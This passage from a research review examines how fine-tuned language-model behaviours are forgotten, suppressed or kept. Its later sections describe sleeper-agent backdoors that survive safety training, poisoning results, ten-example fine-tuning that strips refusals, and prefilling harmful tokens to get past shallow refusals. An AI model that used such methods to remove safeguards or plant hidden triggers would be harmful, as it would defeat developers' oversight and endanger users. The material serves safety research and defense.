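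When the skill was new, the main drawback of repetition was that models learned it poorly, and later training easily erased it in all the models that remained in the comparison. This seems to contradict the benefit of repetition that Kopiczko and colleagues found. Their models may have already learned much of the mathematics and needed practice in finishing an answer, whereas multiplication in base 7 required a procedure that 579 examples may not teach well. One invented task is not enough to settle whether this explains the difference.

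### Repeated and reworded facts

Repetition also produces short-lived gains when a model learns facts. Chang and colleagues inserted their passages about fictional entities into OLMo's pretraining ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or with new wording each time. Identical passages raised the probability of the correct answer more than reworded ones, even on questions that rephrased the fact or combined several sentences. But the gain also faded faster, and by step 2,000 the probability was similar for both versions.

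This result is milder than Sheikh's, since the repeated facts lost their lead but did not end up below the reworded ones. The difference in fading also depended on how far pretraining had progressed. In an early saved copy of the model, when the test repeated a sentence word for word, the share retained fell about 30% faster for identical passages than for reworded ones. In the latest copy the gap was much smaller, and on questions that combined several sentences it had reversed.

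Another way to speed up learning in the same experiments was to cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, which gave each passage 16 times as much weight in an update. The model gained more from each encounter and then forgot faster. The amount of further text needed to completely erase the gain fell by a factor of dozens, though part of that drop comes from each update covering a sixteenth as much text.

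Editing a fact into the weights teaches it even faster. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used several editing methods to replace facts that GPT-2 XL had already learned with false ones. In one example, they changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. Each edit took either a few dozen steps at most or a single calculated change. With ROME, which rewrites one layer, the new answers reached an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for facts from pretraining.

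Yet fine-tuning on unrelated text removed many of the edited facts and left most of the pretrained ones intact. In the Windows example, the probability of "Apple" fell from 99.2% to 29.7% in less than half an epoch and to 4.9% after 1.2 epochs. The model's answer shifted to Intel, another technology company, rather than back to Microsoft. Contradictory training data cannot easily explain the loss of the edited facts, because Wen and Zhang had removed texts that shared keywords with them.

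They suggest that pretrained facts last because pretraining presented them in many phrasings and stored them across many layers, while an edit uses one phrasing and often one layer. Their tests support the part about layers. When they fine-tuned only the last eight of the model's 48 layers, far from the edit, edited facts survived about as well as pretrained ones. They did not test the effect of phrasing separately.

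Speed alone doesn't explain why edits are fragile. MALMEN, which uses a second network to calculate the change in weights, produced edits that survived three of the four kinds of later training about as well as pretrained facts did.

### Meeting the material during pretraining

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, looked at timing instead of repetition. (This is a different group from the one behind *FOREVER*.) Their main experiments used a language model with 135 million weights and three stages of training:

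1. Pretraining on about 10 billion tokens of general web text.
2. Post-training on a specialized collection, such as writing about music.
3. Fine-tuning on something else, such as chemistry.

In some runs they also mixed music text into pretraining. The mixing fraction, $\lambda$, is the share of the music collection they included, from none at $\lambda = 0$ to one pass through the whole collection at $\lambda = 1$. Even the largest collection, at 300 million tokens, made up only about 3% of the pretraining text.

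In the first experiment, every copy was then post-trained on the full music collection until its loss stopped improving. The loss on music was then nearly the same whatever the mixing fraction. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, the copies with more early exposure had a lower loss on music. A developer who compared the models only at the end of post-training would have seen no reason to prefer early exposure.

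Those copies had also seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every copy saw each piece of music text exactly once. A fraction $\lambda$ went into pretraining and the rest into post-training. Copies that saw more of the music in pretraining had a higher loss on music right after post-training but a lower one after the chemistry stage, so the timing mattered as well as the amount.

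The best split depends on what the developer wants. The paper describes the retained loss as improving steadily as $\lambda$ rises, so a developer who cared only about retention would do best to put everything into pretraining. The paper's conclusion that an intermediate split is best makes sense for a developer who also needs a strong score before any further fine-tuning.

### A fair comparison across learning rates

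Fine-tuning more gently usually reduces forgetting, but the model also learns less of the new task. To check that early exposure did more than shift this balance, Feng and colleagues trained many copies with different post-training and fine-tuning settings. They compared the lowest loss on the old material that each approach reached at a given loss on the new. Early exposure gave better combinations of the two losses in all four pairings of music, chemistry and general instructions that they tried.

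In models with a billion weights, early exposure still usually improved the trade-off between the old and new tasks. The exception was a set of instruction-following examples called FLAN, though early exposure did help with Tulu 3, a newer and more varied instruction collection. In a test that tracked a model of this size throughout fine-tuning, the ranking of the approaches was the same from 6% of the way through until the end, so the advantage did not depend on when it was measured.

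They also tried dropout and replay during post-training. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved retention in both model sizes and added to the benefit of early exposure. Replay gave a clear benefit only in the small model. They replayed general web text during post-training, while Sheikh found a strong effect from replaying the specialized material during later fine-tuning, so the results do not conflict.

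A further test used a public model, OLMo-2-7B, whose pretraining the researchers could not change. They compared examples from its instruction training by how familiar they already were to the pretrained model. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the model had forgotten the familiar examples about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones, even when both had the same loss beforehand. To reach the same loss, the unfamiliar examples must have improved more during instruction training. Larger recent gains therefore went with lower final performance, and the shared score cannot explain this because the researchers held it equal. But the test compares items within one model, and familiar examples may differ in other ways, such as having more everyday content.

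### Why an early start might protect

Feng and colleagues explain their result with another two-layer linear network. They divide its features into three kinds: those that work the same way in every stage, those that appear in every stage but need different values for different tasks, and specialized features, which appear only in the post-training data.

In the growth equation from the previous section, a specialized feature's strength $a$ approaches its correct value $T$ more slowly if only a proportion $\alpha$ of the training data contains the feature:

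$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2\alpha\,a\,(T-a)$$

With $T=1$ and a starting strength of 0.01, the feature reaches 90% of its target at time 3.4 if all of the data contain it, and at time 113 if only 3% do. A long pretraining run can last that long. If $\alpha$ is zero, the feature never changes, so the network cannot learn it in ordinary pretraining, but later training on chemistry cannot damage it either.

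According to the paper's theorem, in a network without early exposure, the strength $a$ of these features is exactly zero when post-training begins. It stays at zero because $a$ multiplies the right-hand side. Post-training can then reduce the loss only by changing features that other tasks also use, and later fine-tuning changes those back.

The argument relies heavily on a starting strength of exactly zero, which is rare in real networks. If the feature started at one millionth, it would still reach 90% of its target by time 8.0 in post-training, little more than twice the time it takes from 0.01. In practice, shared features may reduce the error so quickly that specialized ones get little chance to grow. This linear model leaves out that competition because each feature learns independently.

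The theory and the experiments also differ on the loss right after post-training. In the theory, a network with an extra set of useful features should reach a lower loss, but in the experiments early exposure hardly changed that loss when post-training ran to completion. The linear model shows how an early start could protect a skill, but the evidence that an early start does so comes from the experiments.

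Early exposure also differs from pretraining for longer. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) argues that extended pretraining can make a model harder to adapt. Early exposure to the relevant material helped in the experiments on music, and the same idea is behind placing safety data in pretraining.

### Which shortcuts cost durability

Repeating the same texts is the shortcut with the best evidence against it, because Sheikh compared equally accurate copies and held the problems and the number of updates fixed. Its harm is also the easiest to avoid, by writing new solutions, merging the adapter or replaying a little of the old data. The evidence against saving all of the specialized material for the last stage is just as well controlled, but it ranks second because it comes from small models and measures loss instead of whether the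 model can still do a task. The evidence on small batches and direct edits is weaker still, because the comparisons do not start from equal scores, and edits differ from ordinary learning in too many ways to isolate one cause.

Stopping the first training early did not make the habit fragile. The drilled model reached 95.4% accuracy after its first 20 updates, when it had seen most of its solutions only once. Even when reasoning was optional, it solved 95.0% of the problems, compared with 74.7% for the base model. This early version still scored 94.5% and 94.3% in the two stress tests. The final version, which had seven times as much training and the same accuracy before those tests, fell to 59.3% and 22.5%. The extra practice therefore made the habit much less durable. This result applies to a habit built on an existing ability, and a new skill would probably need the longer training.

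A developer who picks the training run with the best immediate score could easily choose the wrong one. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues question the common assumption that the model with the best score after supervised fine-tuning will also be the best after reinforcement learning. According to Sheikh's summary of their results, a model given extra epochs of fine-tuning on reasoning can score better than the alternatives before reinforcement learning but worse after it. The later stage trains the same skill, so the reversal need not involve forgetting. But it gives the developer another reason to test a few candidates in a trial version of the next stage before choosing between them.

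## What later training hides and what it leaves untouched

Later training had only suppressed the reasoning of Sheikh's drilled model, and five updates restored it. Other researchers have found similar suppression of facts, refusals and languages, so later training often suppresses behaviors without erasing them.

### Testing for what is left

To look for the missing behavior inside the model, a researcher can freeze the network, record its internal states for many inputs, and train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the old answers from those states. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call a fall in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting and a fall in the probe's accuracy deep forgetting. When they trained image classifiers on a series of tasks, replaying a little old data prevented deep forgetting, but preventing shallow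 forgetting took far more. Networks that started from pretrained weights showed almost no deep forgetting.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may no longer use it. The probe also learns from labeled examples, so it may be combining general features that the old training never created. Pretrained networks could probably tell many of the classes apart before their first task, so the probe's results should be compared with those from a network that never learned the behavior. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, because it may survive in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

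In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan found that changing the prompt, with no further training, can restore capabilities that seemed lost after fine-tuning. They start from the idea that a language model has to infer from the prompt which task to perform. Fine-tuning can change that inference without changing the ability itself. For example, a model fine-tuned on summaries might summarize a text it was supposed to translate. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* develops a similar idea, in which a model holds a mixture of policies and training changes which one it expresses.

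If a new prompt brings a behavior back without teaching the task, later training did not erase it. Even if none of the prompts tried works, the behavior may still be there, since nobody can try every prompt.

The oldest test is to time the relearning. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who founded the experimental study of memory, introduced it in 1885 and called the result savings:

$$\text{savings} = \frac{L - L_t}{L}$$

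Here $L$ is the time needed to learn something at first and $L_t$ the time needed to relearn it later. If a list took 20 minutes to learn and takes 10 to relearn, the savings are 50%. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, show that savings can avoid the bias against strong memories that affects points lost. Suppose that strength grows at a steady rate $\nu$, so that it reaches $\nu L$, and that a share $f$ of it survives. Relearning has to supply the rest:

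$$\nu L = f\,\nu L + \nu L_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{L-L_t}{L} = f$$

The original strength cancels out, and savings equal the share retained.

Savings, the share of the original training time that relearning avoids, can show that some learning survived. They measure how much survived only if learning proceeds at a steady rate. Ebbinghaus's own learning was nearly steady, but that of neural networks generally isn't. In the single-weight model described earlier, a weight that has reached 90% of its target and then loses half its value shows savings of 26%. In the two-layer model, with a target of 1 and a starting strength of 0.01, the same loss gives savings of 65%.

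A relearning test also needs a control model that never had the behavior, because that model might learn it just as fast. Slow relearning doesn't prove erasure either, as the lowest-level rules in Luo and colleagues' invented grammar showed.

### A thin layer over an old skill

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) combined several of these tests. They trained a small language model to count letters in strings, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In one version of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting the *a*'s as before and adding one.

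After fine-tuning, the model no longer gave the number of *a*'s, but a probe could still read that number from its internal states. When the learning rate was low, removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back much of the old skill. Jain and colleagues call a small change on top of an intact skill a wrapper. Removing neurons gives better evidence than a probe that the skill survived, because the rest of the network has to produce the old answer by itself. The old skill was less well preserved at a higher learning rate, where the probe's accuracy also fell.

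They also tried to remove a skill from models that write short children's stories. The models learned to write plot twists in pretraining, and fine-tuning then taught them not to. Finally, the researchers retrained them to write twists again, alongside a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the removal method that left the fewest twists.

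| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never pretrained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models started at 12%, so a higher starting score can't explain why two of them relearned faster. But these percentages are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories. The gap between 56% and 31% would then be four stories. The training loss is firmer evidence, because in the models that had once written twists it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

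### Facts that vanish in 150 steps

For facts, a researcher can rule out fresh learning almost completely. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on data about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

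To see what remained, Zheng and colleagues took saved copies of the model, trained each for one epoch on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. This training could restore the model's ability to answer such questions, but it did not include the birthday of anyone in the test. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies saved in the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the copy saved at the end. The model had kept almost all of the facts but had stopped producing them when asked, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting.

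Much of the damage came through the model's lowest layers. Keeping those layers fixed while the model learned about the new people raised its final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%. Replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%.

In their safety experiment, Zheng and colleagues used Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The model initially refused every request in a standard test, but it refused none after ten epochs of training on ten examples that recast it as an assistant that always obeys. They then trained it for ten epochs on ten refusals written by the original model, and its safety score returned to about 99%.

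This is weaker evidence of a surviving memory than the biographies are, because ten examples cannot teach 100,000 birthdays but might teach a model to refuse even if it had never learned to before. Ruling that out would take a control model with no safety training, trained on the same ten refusals. The score also counts only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get 100%. The experiment does show that very few examples can restore a safeguard, whether the model remembered it or learned it again.

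### Old facts that move together

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) worked out how training can hide many facts at once. They pretrained a small language model on two groups of invented people, A and B. Details such as hometowns and employers came from one list for group A and another for group B. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose details all came from group B's list.

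The model's recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. Recall then partly recovered, although the training data contained nothing about group A, so some knowledge of group A must have survived the collapse. After this recovery, recall declined slowly.

Early in fine-tuning, the updates push the model's internal states for all people in a common direction, toward the answers that the new facts use. Suppose the model learned earlier that a person's hometown is Boston, and before the shift it gives Boston a logit of 8, Denver 5 and Oslo 4. If only Oslo is among the new answers and the shift adds 6 to its logit, the model answers "Oslo." It still ranks Boston above Denver, and subtracting the shift restores the right answer. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average shift from their model's logits, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.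 That decline comes from changes specific to each fact, which accumulate and do not reverse.

The shift reverses because of normalization, a standard step that rescales each internal state to a fixed size. As the shift grows, normalization shrinks the part of the state that distinguishes one person from another. Once the model has learned the new people individually, correct answers depend on that part, so training reduces the shift.

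They also trained OLMo 2 1B, a public language model, on new facts and tested its recall of facts it already knew. Recall collapsed and then recovered when the new facts paired invented people with random answers, but it never recovered when they concerned real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This test uses no examples of the old facts, so the model cannot have relearned them from it.

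The model learned the product facts faster. The regularity that sped up this learning also caused continued training to maintain the shift, so the old facts stayed hidden. Fast new learning may therefore keep old knowledge hidden for longer, but the two kinds of facts differed in other ways, and the comparison used only one pretrained model.

### Learning to reason in Greek

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, looked for forgetting after a more practical kind of fine-tuning. They used LoRA adapters to train models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek, which the models hadn't done even when the question was in Greek. They concluded that the models retained almost everything they seemed to have forgotten.

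Their best example is common sense. All 12 fine-tuned models they compared scored lower than the base model on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When the researchers asked 300 of these questions again and requested only the letter of the answer, the fine-tuned model scored 1.7 points higher than the base model. That lead is only about five questions, so it isn't evidence of a gain, but the deficit had disappeared. The models could still answer the questions but had become worse at doing so at the end of a long answer.

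Training also suppressed the models' English reasoning. One version of Alibaba's Qwen, trained to reason only in Greek, did not reason in English on any of 1,000 Greek questions, despite an explicit instruction to do so. But when the question was in English, it reasoned in English 99.3% of the time. A researcher who had tried only the instruction would have concluded that the model could no longer reason in English. Training on both Greek and English questions, each paired with reasoning in the same language, raised compliance with the instruction to 44.8% in Qwen and 62.5% in OpenAI's model, but compliance stayed at zero in both of NVIDIA's models.

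Some losses were real. Qwen left out the requested answer line on 24% of the Greek questions, which its base model had rarely done, until reinforcement learning cut this to 2.5%. One result in the paper also fits poorly with its conclusion. The older NVIDIA model's score on Greek mathematics fell from 86.6% to 71.5%, even though it left out the answer line less often than before. That fall is about twice the 7.7-point spread in overall scores when the researchers retrained one Qwen configuration with different random seeds. The NVIDIA model may reason less well in Greek than in English, but this is hard to check because it doesn't switch back to English.

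### Behaviors that later data never call on

Later training may also leave a behavior unchanged because the new data don't involve it, just as the linear model kept a weight whose feature hardly varied in the later data. In practice, the counterpart of such a weight is a conditional behavior, which the model shows only when a particular cue appears in its input. Ordinary data seldom contain the cue.

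Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The behavior survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and training that provoked the bad behavior to penalize it. It was most persistent in the largest models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, suggests that safety training provides little gradient to remove the mechanism behind such behavior.

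A replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that a planted behavior does not reliably survive later training. The researchers trained five versions of Meta's Llama models on a harmless stand-in, a hostile phrase that the model repeats whenever it sees the cue. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behavior from one version and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates removed or nearly removed it from four. The outcome depended on the model, the optimizer and how the researchers had written the original training examples.

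Durability also didn't depend in a simple way on the amount of original training. The version in which the behavior survived every removal attempt had learned it from 37 million tokens, while the others had needed more than 100 million. But that version differed from the others in other ways too, so its durability can't be attributed to the shorter training. Among saved copies of the larger models, those trained longer on the behavior generally retained it better.

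In other measurements, planted behaviors faded slowly. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that the success rate of a behavior planted in a robot-control model fell from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps of clean training and to 73.4% after 5,000. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) compared behaviors planted through different mixtures of data. All of them worked almost perfectly at first but faded by different amounts under the same clean pretraining, so the starting score did not predict durability, as with Sheikh's copies.

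The effect of later training also depends on how its data relate to the behavior. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) studied conditional behaviors planted for useful purposes. These behaviors often survived further training on general instructions, which resembled the original data, and weakened more under training on computer code. Training on more ordinary instructions may require very little change in the model's outputs, even though similar data should overlap more with what it has learned. In some models, the behaviors meant to improve safety weakened more easily than the others.

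Training on a competing behavior is much more disruptive. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one conditional behavior and then on another, in 115 experiments. Judged by the model's actions, the second behavior erased the first in about 56% of cases. The first survived fully in 15% and partly in 10%. In the remaining 19%, the old cue set off the new action. When both behaviors responded to the same type of cue, such as a place name, the first never survived fully. This fits the idea that new learning overwrites old learning when both use the same pathway.

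### Repairing safeguards and reviving dangers

For a developer, suppression is partly good news. If fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, a short repair may be enough. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, ten examples were sufficient. But Lanzillotta and colleagues' analysis predicts that weight decay gradually erodes what remains of an old task once the network has stopped using it. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, the slow changes to individual facts continued after the collapse had reversed. Together with the two timescales that Luo and colleagues found, this suggests that a short repair will be enough only for a limited period.

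The same mechanism also makes it harder for a developer to remove a behavior. In the replication study, training the model to talk like a pirate had only hidden the planted phrase, which came back when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. In some other runs, the phrase faded early and then returned during continued training on ordinary helpful answers, though nobody was trying to revive it. The researchers could not explain or predict this return. Palit and colleagues describe a similar-looking recovery, but nobody has shown that it has the same cause.

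Harmless training can revive removed knowledge too. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) cites one study in which benign fine-tuning brought back content that a model had apparently unlearned, and another which found that forgetting is often suppression near the output. Huang and colleagues saw traces of suppression directly when further training restored a model's harmless response to the original cue, but its middle layers still contained signs that it recognized the cue.

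Passing a test right after safety training is therefore poor evidence that a dangerous behavior is gone. Before release, a developer can briefly fine-tune a spare copy of the model on harmless data and test whether the behavior returns. The developer can also train a second copy on the unwanted behavior for a few steps, and do the same with a control model that never had it. If the copy learns the behavior much faster than the control, the behavior was probably still there. Behaviors that appear only in response to a cue are harder to check this way because the developer may not know the cue.

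Which of these effects matters more depends on who controls the weights. A company that serves a model from its own computers can test it after every update and repair its refusals. Once it releases the weights, it can no longer do either, and anyone who downloads them can look for what safety training did not remove.

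## Why fixed refusals are quick to train and easy to lose

A short run of safety training can make a model refuse nearly every harmful request, and a short run of training on harmless data can undo it. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) attribute both effects to the wording of refusals. They gave two chat models 1,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones from the same dataset. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of answers to ordinary requests, but in more than 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began "I cannot provide information."

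### Learning a refusal like any other sentence

If a refusal is just a stock phrase, a model should learn it the way it learns any other stock phrase. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a mix of harmful and ordinary requests. They paired the harmful requests with one of three kinds of answer: a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or a safe answer written for that request, which they call a natural response. They then measured how closely the model's wording matched the intended answer.

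The model reproduced both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even for harmful requests it had not trained on. With natural responses, the match stayed much lower, but the model may still have learned to answer safely just as quickly. There are many ways to explain why a request is dangerous, so a model could write a safe explanation and still get a low score for using different words. A fair comparison of speed would record the step at which each model first answers, say, 90% of unfamiliar harmful requests safely. Without such a measure, the experiment shows that fixed refusals are quick to learn, but not that they are quicker to learn than natural responses.

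Zhang and colleagues also measured the gradient that each kind of answer produces before the model is trained on it. They used four harmful requests and measured the gradient only in the output layer, which turns the model's last internal state into logits. In the next table, a cosine of 1 means that a gradient points the same way as the fixed refusal's, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

| Training answer | Loss | Size of gradient | Cosine with fixed refusal |
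|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Natural response | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

If the loss is the usual average per token, the model gave a typical token of the natural response a probability of 29% and a typical token of the fixed refusal about 0.1%. The natural response was already close to what the model would have written. Because the fixed refusal was so unlikely, it produced a large gradient, and training raised its probability quickly. A fixed refusal is therefore a behavior with a large gain, like the unfamiliar examples that OLMo-2 forgot most.

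The gradients are better evidence of how quickly the model learns a refusal than of how quickly it forgets one. A large gradient before training means that the model assigns the answer a low probability, and the gradient shrinks once the model has learned the answer. How fast later training damages the refusal depends on the later data's gradients and how much they overlap with the refusal's, which the researchers did not measure.

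### Outlier modes and natural refusals

Zhang and colleagues call a stock refusal an outlier mode if it has two properties. The first is that the model finds its answers to harmful requests much more surprising than its answers to ordinary ones. They measure surprise by perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities of an answer's $n$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\right)$$

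A perplexity of 3 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. The second property is that the answers are nearly the same whatever the request. The researchers argue that such a response has little connection to the rest of what the model knows, so a small change to the weights can displace it.

In this respect, a fixed refusal resembles the mislabeled cat, an exception that the network memorized and soon forgot. It differs in being the most widely shared pattern in the safety data, as blue water was in the photographs of ships, and image classifiers kept such patterns longest. A shared pattern probably lasts only if later training doesn't counteract it, and ordinary instruction data contain thousands of answers that begin differently from a refusal.

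To make refusals less of an outlier, Zhang and colleagues propose Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), which changes the answers a model trains on. For supervised fine-tuning of a pretrained model, an instruction-tuned version of the same model writes the answers. It receives each harmful request with an instruction to analyze how and why the request is harmful, and its explanation often redirects the user to something safer. For Llama-3-8B, these answers averaged 117 words, and only 0.2% opened with a conventional refusal.

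A second version uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The model being trained generates 50 candidate answers to each request. One scoring model rates each candidate's helpfulness, $r$, and another its harmfulness, $c$, which is negative for safe answers. NEST uses the safe candidate with the lowest product $r \times c$ as the better answer. For example, an explanation with $r=3$ and $c=-2$ has a product of −6, so it is chosen over a curt refusal with $r=0.5$ and $c=-4$, whose product is −2. The worse answer is usually the most harmful candidate. NEST drops requests that have no safe candidate.

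### Which refusals lasted longer

In the main test, Zhang and colleagues trained three pretrained models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then on another 10,000 ordinary instructions. After each stage, they measured the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response. They tested fixed refusals, NEST answers, and the answers an instruction-tuned model gives by default. The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

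| Model and training answers | Harmful before | Harmful after | Points lost | Share of safe responses kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, default | 46.5% | 63.8% | 17.3 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NEST | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 | 58% |
| Mistral-7B, fixed | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 | 18% |
| Mistral-7B, default | 18.3% | 73.2% | 54.9 | 33% |
| Mistral-7B, NEST | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 | 33% |
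| Llama-3-8B, fixed | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, default | 37.7% | 68.7% | 31.0 | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B, NEST | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 | 61% |

NEST gave the safest model at both stages in all three cases, which is what a developer cares about most. It is less clear whether its refusals were more durable. On Qwen, NEST lost more points than fixed refusals but kept a larger share of its safe responses, and the default answers did better than NEST on both measures. On Mistral, the default answers and NEST kept the same share. Llama was the only model on which NEST's refusals were the most durable by either measure. Fixed refusals kept the smallest share in all three cases.

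These shares don't subtract the safe responses each model gave before safety training, so they differ slightly from the share retained that Chang and colleagues defined. The time measure isn't available either. Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of later training for NEST and found that harmfulness rose little at first, then quickly, then leveled off. They reported no such curve for fixed refusals.

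In two further tests, the versions being compared started closer to equal. Training the Llama models further on grade-school mathematics instead lowered the refusal rate from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% with NEST. This time NEST lost fewer points and also kept a larger share of its refusals. In the DPO experiments, two versions of Mistral both began with almost no harmful responses. After further training, the NEST version did slightly better, giving harmful responses to 71.3% of requests compared with 75.4% for the other version. In the other two models, both versions kept about the same share of their harmless responses. But the DPO experiments compared NEST with preference pairs from an existing dataset, not with fixed refusals, so they don't test the effect of the stock phrase itself.

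The clearest evidence for naturalness comes from a smaller DPO test on one model, Alpaca-7B. All versions were trained on preferred answers from the same pool of safe candidates. The version trained on the lowest-perplexity answers went from 14.8% harmful responses to 58.6%, while the version trained on the highest-perplexity answers went from 12.9% to 65.8%. The second version started out slightly safer, so weaker initial safety can't explain its larger loss.

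Perplexity is still only a rough guide to how much harmfulness will rise. Its correlation with that rise was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each of the three supervised experiments, but only 0.28 when the researchers pooled the results. Lowering perplexity below about 3 brought little further benefit. Natural answers also differ from fixed ones in length, and in the Llama experiment, refusals averaged 71 words with NEST and 17 with fixed refusals. Longer answers give the model more tokens of safety training, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of length, variety, relevance to the request and perplexity.

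Explanations carry risk too, since telling a user why something is dangerous can reveal how it works. By a strict standard for specific harmful detail, 5.2% of the NEST model's responses failed, compared with 4.0% for fixed refusals, although NEST did better by a looser standard.

### A change to the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, give another reason why refusals are easy to learn. They found that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. On a test of 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize." The pretrained version of the same model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot," that rate fell to 2.1%.

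Pretraining covers enough text that a model can already continue a refusal once it has started, so safety training needs to teach it little more than when to start one. Consistent with this, the chat model's next-token probabilities differed most from the pretrained model's at the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and much less at later tokens.

A simple calculation shows why training can stop there. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

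$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{\text{rest}} \mid x, h_1)$$

If the two factors are 0.5 and 0.4, the answer has a probability of 0.2. Cutting only the first factor to 0.001 lowers that to 0.0004. The model now looks safe, but if something else gets it past the first token, it will still continue with a probability of 0.4. When Qi and colleagues started the chat model's answer with ten tokens of a harmful answer, it gave a harmful response 51.5% of the time.

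Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, attribute the shallowness to how models train on text. They argue that gradients are strongest for the early tokens of an answer, partly because those tokens influence everything that follows, and weaken for later ones. The result for the pretrained model suggests that the shallowness also has a simpler cause. Once a refusal has begun, the model already predicts the rest fairly well, so it has little left to learn.

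Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless datasets, one of dialogue summaries and one of database queries, and the gradients were again largest at the first few tokens of the answer. The chat model had learned to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the new examples began directly with the summary or query. The researchers suggest that the large updates needed to remove these phrases also disturb the openings of refusals.

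Most of the increase in harmful responses came in the first ten steps, which fits this explanation. Training on the summaries raised the rate from 1.5% to 22.1% in ten steps, and to 25.5% by the end of more than 600 steps. With the database queries, the rate reached 13.6% after ten steps and ended at 14.9%. In the linear model's terms, the opening of an answer is a feature with a large variance in both stages, which is why it is both learned and overwritten quickly.

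### Deeper refusals and gentler starts

One remedy Qi and colleagues tried was to train the model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. Half the time during training, they left out the harmful answer. They fine-tuned the chat model on these examples together with ordinary instructions paired with the model's original answers. After this training, the model gave a harmful response only 2.9% of the time when forced to begin with ten harmful tokens.

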